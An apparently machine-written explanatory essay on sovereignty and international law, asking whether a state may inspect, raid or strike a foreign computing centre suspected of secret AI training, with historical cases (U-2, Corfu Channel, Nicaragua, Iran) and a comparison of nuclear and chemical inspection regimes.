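# Sovereignty and the Inspection or Raiding of Suspected AI Facilities

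## A suspected computing centre and the law on entering a foreign state

Under the principle of sovereignty, a state has exclusive legal authority over its own territory, and other states may not act there without its permission. A government that suspects another of secretly training artificial intelligence (AI) therefore has no right to enter the buildings that house the computers. In an invented example, the weather-centre case, State A runs a computing site that draws 100 megawatts of electricity and describes it as a weather research centre. State B suspects that the site carries out large training runs, the computations that produce AI models. No treaty between the two states covers computing, and State A declines to let anyone in.

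### Weather research, real and pretended

State A's story is believable because forecasting needs large computers. In 1986 India wanted an American supercomputer to predict the monsoon. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, it could produce an accurate ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful machines took more than 150. It could also be used to design nuclear weapons and break codes. Washington asked for Americans to operate the computer or have the right to inspect it without warning. India objected that this would infringe its sovereignty, and the American negotiators apparently gave way. India ended up with a model of limited power. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that it stayed under direct US security at the national forecasting centre until 1994. The forecasting was genuine,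 and the centre later moved to a much newer Cray for its daily forecasts, according to R&D World's *India's Ministry of Earth Sciences Deploys New Cray XC40 Supercomputers*.

China's purchases met similar suspicion. Time reported in 1993 that the outgoing US president had overridden the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to sell China a Cray, which China promised to use only for forecasting. When China's weather agency later bought an IBM machine, the US government made checks on its use a condition of the export licence. Zaphiris Christidis, the IBM employee who did the checking, told The Next Platform that he went through the usage logs every three months, sorted the jobs by user and application, and never found anything remotely suspicious. His checks are decent evidence about that machine but little evidence about any other, because, as The Next Platform pointed out, a government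 would be unlikely to run classified work on a computer bought from IBM.

Other declarations were false or doubtful. In 1997 a Sun Microsystems computer went to a "Changsha Science and Technology Institute", supposedly for education and research. According to the U.S. House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers* (1999), China's trade ministry later told the US embassy that no such institute existed and that the buyer was a company with military ties. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs* records that Russia's atomic energy ministry sought American machines for two of its sites, including the closed weapons laboratory Arzamas-16, and listed "environmental modelling" among the intended uses.

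Weather research has also served as a cover story for spying. On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2, a high-altitude spy plane of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), near Sverdlovsk in the Urals. In a note to Moscow on 6 May, printed in the U.S. State Department's *United States Intelligence Flights Over the Soviet Union* (1960), the United States called it an "unarmed weather research plane" belonging to the space agency NASA. NASA had told the same story in a press release (1960) the day before. In the version that *U-2 Incident Wrecks Paris Summit Meeting* quotes, the pilot had perhaps fainted from lack of oxygen and the plane had continued on autopilot.

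The weather cover story dated from 1956, according to *U-2 Spy Plane With Fictitious NASA Markings* (Hahn, 2002), and to support it officials hurriedly repainted another U-2 with a made-up NASA serial number and showed it to reporters. In the oral history *The U-2 Spy Plane Incident* (ADST, 2015), an official who was drafting a different statement with the CIA's director when the NASA story came over the wire remembers it as "canned" far in advance and obviously wrong. The story lasted until 7 May, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, revealed that the pilot was alive; the Soviets also had the plane, mostly intact, with its camera, according to the U.S. State Department's *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960*.

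In February 2023 a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Unintended Entry* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, described it as a civilian airship for "research, mainly meteorological, purposes" that the wind had carried off course. US forces shot it down on 4 February. American officials said it belonged to a "fleet" of military surveillance balloons, according to Michigan Public's *China accuses U.S. of flying spy balloons into Chinese airspace* (2023). In *The Foreign Ministry Issues Statement on the US Claim* (2023), the ministry protested against what it called an attack on a civilian craft. Unlike Washington in 1960, China never withdrew its account. That autumn its security ministry announced that it had investigated more than 3,000 foreign-linked weather stations as a possible threat, according to The EurAsian Times'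 *Chinese Spy Agency Claims ‘Eliminating’ Hundreds Of Espionage Hubs Providing Real-Time Data*.

A weather label therefore proves little either way. The Soviets disproved the U-2 cover story with physical evidence, a captured pilot and wreckage. State B has no such evidence. Anything that could confirm or disprove State A's account is inside the building, including any technical differences between weather and AI computing that a trained visitor could detect.

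### Why State B cannot get a warrant

A search warrant has no force outside the territory where the issuing court has authority. In *U.S. v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1988), the Ninth Circuit observed that a warrant from an American magistrate "would be a dead letter in Mexico". Agents of the US Drug Enforcement Administration had searched a suspect's homes there with permission from the head of the Mexican federal judicial police, according to the Federalist Society's summary of the facts. The Supreme Court later reversed the ruling on a point of American constitutional law, but that did not make US warrants valid in Mexico.

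States may object to investigative steps far less intrusive than a search. The U.S. Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 267. Obtaining Evidence Abroad* warns American prosecutors that a foreign government may treat even a telephone call or letter to a witness as a violation of its sovereignty, and may arrest an investigator who turns up in person. The manual usually recommends asking the foreign government for help.

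Many states have treaties for this purpose. Each state names a central authority, generally its justice ministry, to handle requests, and the help can include search warrants, according to the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual Volume 7*. American federal courts may also issue search warrants to assist foreign investigators, the Congressional Research Service notes. The warrant always comes from the courts of the country where the search takes place. This arrangement suits fraud and drug cases, where both governments want the criminal caught. In the weather-centre case, however, State B would be asking State A, the government it suspects, to help investigate an activity that State A's law may well permit.

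### The Lotus rule and the UN Charter

Unless custom or a treaty allows it, a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". The classic statement of this rule is the 1927 *Lotus* judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice. In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish collier on the high seas, and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. France objected, and the two governments took the dispute to the Court, which ruled that Turkey had been free to prosecute. The judges distinguished between exercising power in another state's territory and applying a state's own law at home to things that happened abroad, which they allowed. Lawyers still use this distinction.

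State B may make secret AI training a crime, impose sanctions on State A's companies, and arrest State A's engineers if they visit, but it may not send even one unarmed officer into the facility. The judges gave a similar example. A warship that put an officer aboard a foreign vessel on the high seas to take evidence after a collision would "undoubtedly" break international law. They also held that restrictions on a state's independence "cannot therefore be presumed", so if State A has signed no agreement that limits AI training, the training is lawful even if State B's suspicion is correct.

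The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel reached a similar view in 1978. In an opinion on FBI investigations abroad, it concluded that the sovereignty of other nations limits American authority outside the United States. In a later memorandum, the office criticized the opinion for not explaining the legal basis for this limit.

The United Nations Charter of 1945 adds rules on the use of force and on the UN's own powers. Article 2(1) makes all members sovereign equals, so a weak State A has as much right to refuse entry as a great power. Article 2(4) prohibits members from threatening or using force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except for enforcement under Chapter VII. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed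 attack occurs". The main legal dispute about strikes on suspected weapons sites is whether a state may act before the attack occurs.

The Security Council can override a state's refusal under Chapter VII of the Charter. If it finds a threat to the peace, it may order measures short of force, such as cutting trade and communications, and if those are inadequate it may authorise military action. Members have agreed in Article 25 to carry out its decisions. But a decision needs the votes of nine of the Council's fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes under Chapter VII, so a permanent member could veto an order to open its own computing site.

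### Four ways through the door

These rules leave State B with three lawful ways into the building and one that is normally unlawful.

If State A invites inspectors, their visit is lawful, but State A sets the terms and can make the visit useless. Citing national sovereignty, China refused American checks on exported computers from the early 1980s until June 1998, when it agreed to some. According to the U.S. House Select Committee, China regarded American requests as non-binding, insisted that one of its own ministries carry out any check, controlled the timing, and allowed no checks after a computer's first six months in the country. By mid-November the Americans had recorded one completed check. The committee, which was investigating China's acquisition of American military technology and was not sympathetic to China, called the terms "wholly inadequate". More importantly, it said a visit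 could confirm where a computer was but not what it was computing, a problem that remains even when the host's terms are generous. Officials from the US weapons laboratories thought a computer's use would be easy to conceal.

A treaty right to inspect is consent given in advance. State A agrees, before anyone has accused it of anything, that inspectors may come under stated conditions, and a later refusal breaks the treaty. The log checks at China's weather agency worked the same way on a small scale, through an export licence instead of a treaty. China agreed to give access to the logs in order to get the computer.

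An order from the Security Council under Chapter VII needs no consent from State A at all. It needs the votes.

Entry without consent breaches the Lotus rule even if nobody is hurt. If State B uses force, it also breaches Article 2(4), unless the Council has authorised the operation or State B can make out a case of self-defence. The U-2 flights led to an early dispute over entry without consent. In 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower had proposed that each side let the other photograph its military sites from the air, a plan known as "open skies", and Khrushchev had refused. On 7 May 1960, after the Soviets shot down a U-2, the U.S. State Department blamed Soviet secrecy for the need to gather intelligence and recalled the rejected proposal. In a note of 10 May, the Soviets asked whether their refusal gave the United States the right "to open" a foreign sky by itself. On 11 May Eisenhower defended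 the flights as necessary in the absence of an "open skies" agreement. Whatever one thinks of Soviet secrecy, the Soviets had the stronger argument under the general rule of 1927.

### Inspection, raid, strike and sabotage

An inspection, in the strict sense, is entry by authorised foreign or international officials under a right that the host has accepted or the Security Council has imposed, though people often use the word for any attempt to look inside. A raid is entry by another state's agents or troops without the host's consent, to seize evidence, people or equipment or to destroy the site from within. Under American military doctrine, quoted in The Lightning Press' *Raid*, a raid also ends with a planned withdrawal, so it differs from an occupation.

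A strike is an attack from a distance, by aircraft, missile or drone. (The Pentagon defines the term more broadly, according to Wikipedia's *Military strike*, as any attack meant to damage or destroy an objective or a capability.) Covert sabotage is secret damage that the attacker does not admit, done for instance with malicious software or by a recruited employee, and it may not require any foreigner to cross the border.

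These methods differ most in what State B would learn. Inspectors can compare the machines with the declaration, and clear State A if the declaration is true. Raiders may carry off documents or hardware, but they get only one hurried visit. A strike is likely to destroy much of the evidence along with the computers, so State B might never find out whether it had bombed a weather centre. Sabotage can delay a suspected programme without publicly establishing whether it existed.

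"Diplomatic cover" also has two meanings, and either kind could protect State A's site. The first is legal protection through diplomatic immunity, which shields certain premises and people, above all embassies, from search by the state that hosts them. The second is political protection, which can shield even a site with no immunity. A patron state, meaning a powerful state that protects a weaker one, can veto a Security Council order, block sanctions, or make an attack too dangerous to attempt.

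Governments and scholars hold four main views on what State B should then do. Defenders of consent say it may ask for entry, protest and apply lawful pressure, but must stay out until State A agrees. Advocates of agreed inspection want states to accept rights of entry by treaty before any suspicion arises, so that refusing entry would breach the treaty. Those who would act without consent argue that a grave enough danger can justify a raid or a strike when State A refuses and the Security Council is deadlocked. Supporters of outside monitoring would not enter the site, and would judge it from satellite images, electricity use, chip purchases and other external evidence.

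## The case for requiring the host state's consent

Defenders of a consent requirement object to a right of entry because in practice only strong states could use it. This objection does not depend on believing State A's account of the weather. The leading judgment on the point is a hard case for them because the state that suffered the intrusion was itself at fault.

### The Corfu Channel, 1946–1949

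The strait between the Greek island of Corfu and the mainland runs partly through Albanian waters. In May 1946 Albanian coastal batteries fired on British warships there, according to InforMEA's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949). Britain insisted on its right of passage and sent more ships through on 22 October. Two destroyers hit mines, and more than forty sailors died. When Britain announced it would sweep the channel, Albania objected and proposed that a joint commission first decide which waters to sweep. The Royal Navy went ahead without a commission on 12 and 13 November, in Operation Retail, with an aircraft carrier and cruisers for protection. The minesweepers cut loose 22 mines, and the navy took two of them to Malta for examination.

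Britain wanted the mines partly as evidence. Its lawyers told the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, that whoever had laid the mines might remove them if the navy waited, and that a state may therefore intervene to secure proof for an international tribunal. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949) the judges called this supposed right "the manifestation of a policy of force" and said it had no place in international law, "whatever be the present defects in international organization". They thought intervention to collect evidence was perhaps even less acceptable than other kinds, because it would be "reserved for the most powerful States". The judges also rejected Britain's second defence, that the sweep was an act of self-protection or self-help.

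According to the International Court of Justice's summary of the judgment, the judges held Albania responsible for the explosions by 11 votes to 5 and found the October passage lawful by 14 to 2. The Spectator (1949) reported that the two dissenters on the passage were the Russian and Brazilian judges. All the judges, including the British one, held that the November sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty.

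Britain suffered little for its breach. The judges treated Albania's failure to do its duty after the explosions as an extenuating circumstance, and decided that declaring the breach was sufficient satisfaction for Albania. They used the minefield that the sweep had uncovered as an established fact in the case against Albania, and later that year they awarded Britain about £844,000. But the mines did not show that Albania knew about them, so the case supports raids less than a cynical State B, willing to accept a reprimand, might conclude. To establish Albania's knowledge, the judges relied on its close watch over the strait and on experts who found that its lookouts should have noticed anyone laying mines. They reasoned that a state's exclusive control of its territory often keeps its victims from obtaining direct proof, so the victims deserve "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact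 and circumstantial evidence". Under this approach, State B may not enter State A's territory, but it may argue from what it can see from outside, and a court should not insist on proof that only State A holds.

### Nicaragua, 1986

The Court applied the same principles to a superpower in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and mined Nicaraguan harbours. The judges defined unlawful intervention as coercion over matters that a state may decide freely, such as its political and economic system and its foreign policy. They also held that unauthorised reconnaissance flights infringed Nicaragua's sovereignty, which supports the Soviet side of the U-2 dispute.

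In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the United States complained that Nicaragua was building up its forces beyond any defensive need. The International Court of Justice answered that international law contains no rules, apart from those a state has itself accepted, by which "the level of armaments of a sovereign State can be limited". This applies to weapons the *Lotus* presumption that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit, and it is hard to see why the law should treat computers more strictly than weapons.

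The judgment left states room to apply pressure. The judges found that the American cuts in aid and trade did not breach the customary rule against intervention, although the trade embargo violated a treaty between the two countries. State B could therefore publish its suspicions and, if no agreement forbade it, stop its exports to State A. The Court could not enforce its ruling, however. The United States had withdrawn from the proceedings before the hearings on the merits, and it later vetoed a Security Council resolution that called for compliance.

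### Why an honest state might refuse

These judgments explain why State B must stay out, but not why State A, if it really forecasts the weather, would want to keep inspectors away. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) offers a reason, using a mathematical model of two states, the monitor and the host, that would both gain from limiting arms.

In each round, the monitor either offers to settle its dispute with the host or acts against the host through war, limited strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The host chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. It may then spend an amount *k* on a secret weapons effort, which succeeds in that round with probability λ. If the effort fails, the monitor detects it with probability τ. This probability is higher when the host admits inspectors than when it is closed and the monitor has only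 spies, satellites and intercepted messages.

The host will keep to a deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

S is what the two sides together save by having a deal, and so the largest reward the monitor can offer for good behaviour. G is what the host gains from having the new weapons, compared with being caught and punished. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the reward the host would lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is revealed, either through detection or because the weapons appear. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

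In an invented example that leaves out *k* and δ, the weapons are worth five times S to the host. If a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of success per round, the monitor must be able to detect a failed effort at least 44 per cent of the time. At a 15 per cent chance of success, the figure rises to 71 per cent, so a state that can cheat faster has to open more of its territory.

But inspectors also learn where the buildings stand, how they are guarded and what else goes on inside, all of which would help the monitor in a war. So there is also an upper limit on openness, beyond which the monitor would do better to attack using what it has learned than to keep the deal. If the monitor needs more openness than is safe for the host, no level of inspection works, and the two states arm or fight although both would have preferred a deal. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to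 two states that can both arm, and the main results are the same.

The model also implies that distrust alone never prevents an agreement. If inspection revealed nothing of military value beyond compliance, the two sides could always find a workable deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the host could open up until the monitor was satisfied. In the model, deals can fail because inspection would also expose other military secrets, which even a compliant host may have.

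Britain was in this position between the world wars. It opposed inspection of land and air forces because inspectors would have discovered how little it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The great powers did limit large warships, which took years to build and were hard to hide, so nobody needed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in Iraq, which obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even after suspending its weapons programmes, partly because American intelligence was using the inspections against the regime.

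Much of this evidence consists of what officials said they feared, and officials who want to refuse inspection have good reason to cite security. The model also assumes that the monitor never mistakes an innocent host for a guilty one. That mistake could happen in the weather-centre case, where a forecasting centre that looks from outside like an AI site could bring sanctions on an innocent country. An honest State A would therefore have more to gain from letting inspectors in than the model implies.

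How much State A would lose by allowing a visit depends on what else the computers in the building are used for. If they only forecast rain, a visit exposes little and a refusal is hard to excuse. But if they also plan naval operations or break codes, as Washington feared the supercomputer it was selling to India might, State A has an honest reason to refuse. State B cannot tell from the refusal which case it faces.

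### Powerful states refuse too

During the Cold War, each superpower made this argument about its own territory. A 1951 CIA report quoted by Coe and Vaynman noted that more thorough inspection would give the Soviets less chance of concealment but carry a greater "risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". In a 1959 disarmament proposal at the UN, the Soviet Union accepted that inspections were needed but warned that they would reveal information harmful to security.

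In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so verifying the ban would sometimes require on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year on each side's territory, and Washington wanted seven. As Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could live with, and neither came from a seismologist. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests altogether. Still, a government that offers three inspections has stopped defending sovereignty as an absolute and is bargaining over how much inspection to accept.

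In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused. American policymakers then concluded that they could not accept the proposal either, because it could have brought Soviet inspectors near American stealth technology and radar. The 1987 treaty used narrower measures, including a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

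The Soviet change of mind in those talks is awkward for defenders of consent. According to Coe and Vaynman, the political leaders in Moscow decided that their generals had resisted inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence, and that the visits would barely affect the balance of power. So for years the Soviet military had cited security when it was at least partly trying to avoid embarrassment.

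The United States has also kept a right of refusal in its own law. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges its members to admit inspectors, though managed access lets them protect unrelated secrets during a visit. Section 307 of the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which Congress passed in 1998, allows the president to deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The treaty contains no such exception, and "may" is a low bar. Section 307 cannot change what the United States owes other members under international law, but State A is likely to cite it if an American official demands entry to its computing centre.

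Britain had similarly withheld documents in the Corfu Channel case. The judges asked to see the orders under which the October squadron had sailed, and Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy. The International Court of Justice (1949) drew no adverse conclusion from the refusal.

### Does AI make the problem worse?

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, argues that monitoring an AI agreement can expose sensitive information about the country being monitored. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation. To check that a declared run stayed within its limit, a monitor might ask how many chips it used, how they were connected, how busy they were and what they were working on. The answers could reveal how quickly the other country can mobilise computing power, where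 the bottlenecks are, which sites do secret work and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

Daley extends the comparison using Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), which examines technologies with both civilian and military uses. A missile silo is large, fixed and distinctive. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and is surrounded by commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. A computing cluster has features of both. Its power supply and cooling are visible from outside, but its workload is not, and the same chips may serve a business and an intelligence agency at different times of the same day.

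The argument so far is Coe and Vaynman's, applied to computers. Daley adds a feedback loop. A host that fears espionage restricts the data it supplies. The restrictions leave doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks then revive the host's fear of espionage. AI speeds up this loop and can make agreement harder even as it improves monitoring, because the software that finds a hidden training run in a mass of records can also extract secrets from them. The host also has to worry about what future systems will extract from data it hands over today.

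This warning is plausible, but nobody has yet observed the loop it describes, because no agreement on training runs exists. Daley supports his case with nuclear history and reasoning about incentives, but some of that history is evidence against it. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of strategic weapons in 1964, then reached agreement in the SALT I talks. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the difference. The missile-factory sensor of 1987 also made agreement easier because it revealed less. Better technology makes agreement harder if it lets inspectors learn more from each visit, but easier if it replaces visits or limits them to answering one question.

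Which of these will hold for AI depends on whether engineers can build the computing equivalent of that sensor. Daley calls the required property "filterability", meaning that the host should be able to check what a monitor collected, kept and passed on. He mentions recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but says it is conjecture whether such methods would withstand a hostile state. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also identifies two central challenges, the conflict between transparency and security and the difficulty of proving that something is not happening, but concludes that AI verification "may be workable".

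Daley also limits his claim by assuming that both countries want warning of each other's progress. If one of them expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance, it has no motive to accept monitoring, and better sensors will not give it one. An advanced State A might refuse monitoring for that reason while citing sovereignty.

### Military AI and China's position

Governments have seldom needed to refuse inspection of military AI, because they kept it out of most of the rules from the start. Article 2(3) of the EU's 2024 AI Act exempts AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, so its legislators had little choice. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, has similar limits. Article 3 excludes national defence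 and does not require parties to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law.

Neither text would let foreign officials into a computing centre, but the exemptions give State A a second defence. If its weather story is disproved, State A can say that the site is military, and even a country bound by both texts would then have to explain very little. The AI Act's exemption depends on the word "exclusively", however, so a system that also serves civilian customers stays within the Act.

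The international statements on military AI set out principles that governments endorse without accepting legal obligations, and none provides for inspectors. They include the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, and the texts from the summits on military AI in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña. Neither the United States nor China signed the A Coruña text of February 2026. Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40 per cent of all arms control agreements also have no oversight, and called this a political choice.

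China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that states "should respect other countries' national sovereignty and strictly abide by their laws" when they supply AI products and services abroad. It opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs, and says that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have an equal right to develop and use the technology. The initiative does not mention raids on data centres, so it does not settle the weather-centre case, but equal rights to develop AI, combined with respect for local law, leave little basis for a foreign government to demand entry. China's position is compatible with access that it has agreed to, since it is a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention and has accepted that treaty's inspectors.

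### Iran's argument in 2026

Iran is the most pressing current example of the case for consent, and an unusual one because it has already consented to inspections. Its safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, gives inspectors a right of access. Since American and Israeli forces bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, however, Iran has kept inspectors away from the damaged ones.

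Its ambassador, Najafi (2026), set out the legal argument on 9 September in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*. Najafi told the agency's board that treaties cannot be applied without regard to circumstances. Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allow a state to suspend an obligation when events make it impossible to perform or radically change the circumstances. Najafi said that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible" and that the agency had itself withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons. Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended" its obligations, Najafi said, but was unable to perform them.

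Najafi also cited "persistent threats" of further attack. In November Iran told the agency that even talks on resuming inspections could not proceed while the American president kept threatening its nuclear facilities, according to Stephanie Liechtenstein's Associated Press report *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential. On 18 November Najafi again addressed the board and said that holding Iran responsible for the disruption would reverse cause and effect and blame the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by PressTV, which is Iranian state television.

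Iran's fear closely fits Coe and Vaynman's model. An inspector who confirms the location of Iran's enriched uranium in effect also confirms a target, and the states that most want to know that location include those that bombed Iran. Other governments share part of the concern. Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna (2026) lists a joint statement by 15 states, including Brazil, China, Russia and South Africa, on prohibiting attacks and threats of attack against nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards.

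The argument is weaker legally. Article 61 concerns the permanent disappearance or destruction of something the treaty cannot work without, and a temporary impossibility justifies suspension only while it lasts. Article 62 is similarly hard to satisfy, and courts have almost never found that a state met its conditions. Rubble and unexploded bombs may well make it impossible to visit a particular hall for a time, but they do not stop Iran from reporting how much uranium it has and where. It is also hard for Iran to invoke rules on suspension while denying that it has suspended anything.

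Western governments reply that Iran gave its consent long ago. In November 2025 Britain's ambassador said that a resolution before the IAEA's board asked for "no more than what Iran is already legally obligated to provide", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. A year later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The IAEA called the lack of information a proliferation concern, but it also encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" for the inspectors' return.

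### Judging one's own case

The main objection to requiring consent, which Iran's critics are making, is that it lets the suspect decide whether anyone may investigate. A state that is cheating has the most reason to refuse, and it can cite sovereignty as a respectable excuse. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, expects similar abuse even of treaties, arguing that Beijing favors arms control on AI because it intends to cheat while American law holds the United States to its promises. The institute's comparisons with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and with the Soviet Union show that a government can sign a limit and evade it, but they are weak evidence of what China plans to do.

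Defenders of consent can answer that forced entry has the same defect, because it makes State B the judge of its own suspicions. State B may judge badly, as senior American officials did when they wrongly took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign of hidden weapons. State A's refusal does not settle the matter in its favour either. State B can treat the refusal as evidence, weigh it alongside everything visible from outside, and respond by cutting off trade. Under the Corfu Channel judgment, a court can also draw inferences from circumstantial evidence.

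A court, however, also needs State A's consent. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, so State A may be able to block a lawsuit as well as an inspection. A judgment may also come too late. In the 1949 case, the mines had already exploded, and the court could still award compensation. A secret training run may end, and its operators may copy the resulting model to other countries, before State B can bring a case. If consent is always required, State B will sometimes have to stay out of a facility even though its suspicions are correct. State A could spare both states that outcome by consenting to inspections before anyone accuses it.

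## The case for agreeing to inspections in advance

In March 1921 German officials refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon*, which was carrying munitions for Poland, through the Kiel Canal. Germany had signed the Treaty of Versailles as a defeated power and promised in it to keep the canal open, but it argued that no treaty could take away its sovereign right to stay neutral in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia. The Permanent Court of International Justice rejected this argument in 1923. It held that a state does not abandon its sovereignty by making a binding promise, because the power to make such promises is part of sovereignty.

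Inspection treaties rest on the same idea, and their advocates think the timing of the agreement matters most. Before any accusation, a government does not know whether it will be the accuser or the accused, so it has reason to accept rules it could live with in either position. Having rules in place also makes a refusal more suspicious. If State A had signed a treaty that protected its unrelated secrets during a visit, it would have fewer honest reasons to keep inspectors out of the weather centre.

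Governments have written several such procedures for nuclear and chemical weapons. They differ mainly in who has to persuade whom before inspectors go in and how long the host can delay them.

### Nuclear inspections: consultation, then notice

The IAEA has always worked by consent. Its statute lets it apply safeguards (checks that nuclear material is not going into weapons) when a state or the parties to an agreement ask for them. According to the IAEA's safeguards texts (2026), the agency set out its principles so that governments could "determine in advance the circumstances and manner" of its checks.

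Most countries without nuclear weapons have a standard safeguards agreement under which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency make routine visits to declared plants. If the agency decides that the information it has, including the state's own explanations, is not adequate for its task, it may ask for a special inspection, which can cover other places and information. The state and the agency must then consult at once, but the agency gets the extra access only "in agreement with the State", and a dispute about whether it needs the access can go to arbitration. The agency's board of governors can cut this process short by deciding that action is "essential and urgent" and calling on the state to comply. If the state still refuses, the board can report it to the Security Council. No step has a deadline in hours or days, so a government can delay access by prolonging the consultations.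 It can also refuse outright, as North Korea did when the agency asked for a special inspection in 1993.

In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states may add to their safeguards agreements. According to the IAEA, its main aim is to provide assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities. A state that accepts the protocol files a fuller declaration and grants inspectors "complementary access", which they can use to check that a place holds no undeclared nuclear material or to clear up inconsistencies in the state's declaration.

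International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors must usually give at least 24 hours' notice. The minimum drops to two hours when inspectors already at a nuclear site for another inspection or to verify its design want to see another place there, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021). The agency may give even less notice in exceptional circumstances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. The 24-hour minimum applies to places the state has not declared, so inspectors can give the least warning at sites the state has already opened to them.

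At an undeclared location, nuclear inspectors first take environmental samples, for example by wiping surfaces for traces of uranium, and use other instruments if the samples are inconclusive. Sampling suits nuclear work because its traces are hard to remove, but it would not detect a deleted training run, which leaves no physical residue.

Under the protocol, the host may also request managed access to protect commercial information, for safety, or to keep knowledge useful for making nuclear weapons from spreading. The arrangements must still let the agency obtain credible assurance that there is no undeclared activity. When the United States prepared to join, the letter that opens *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) told the president that a side arrangement listed "particular, but not all" of the measures the country intended to use to protect its sensitive information. Leaving some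 measures unlisted gives a host room to improvise when the inspectors arrive.

### The chemical challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 gives the accused state much less say. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and have it carried out "anywhere without delay". Where possible, the member should first ask the accused state for an explanation, which is due within ten days, but it may demand an inspection without asking.

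The voting rule is the most unusual part, because an inspection goes ahead unless the treaty organisation's 41-member Executive Council votes to stop it. It can do so only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping an inspection takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. Under the chemical rule, State A would therefore need 31 other states to vote against inspecting its building, whereas State B would need nine votes and no veto to get an inspection through the Security Council.

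The treaty gives the accused state some protection against abuse. The accuser must hand over the information behind its suspicion, and if the council later finds that the accuser abused the right to request an inspection, it considers whether the accuser should pay towards the inspection. The inspection team may not include nationals of either state. The accuser may send an observer. The host can refuse the observer, but the refusal goes into the final report.

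Managed access is the main way a host protects its secrets during an inspection. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows a host to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, limit the analysis of samples to the presence or absence of listed chemicals, or ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. In exceptional cases, the host may admit only one or two inspectors to part of a site. In return, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look in from the doorway. The host's right to protect national security does not allow it to conceal a breach.

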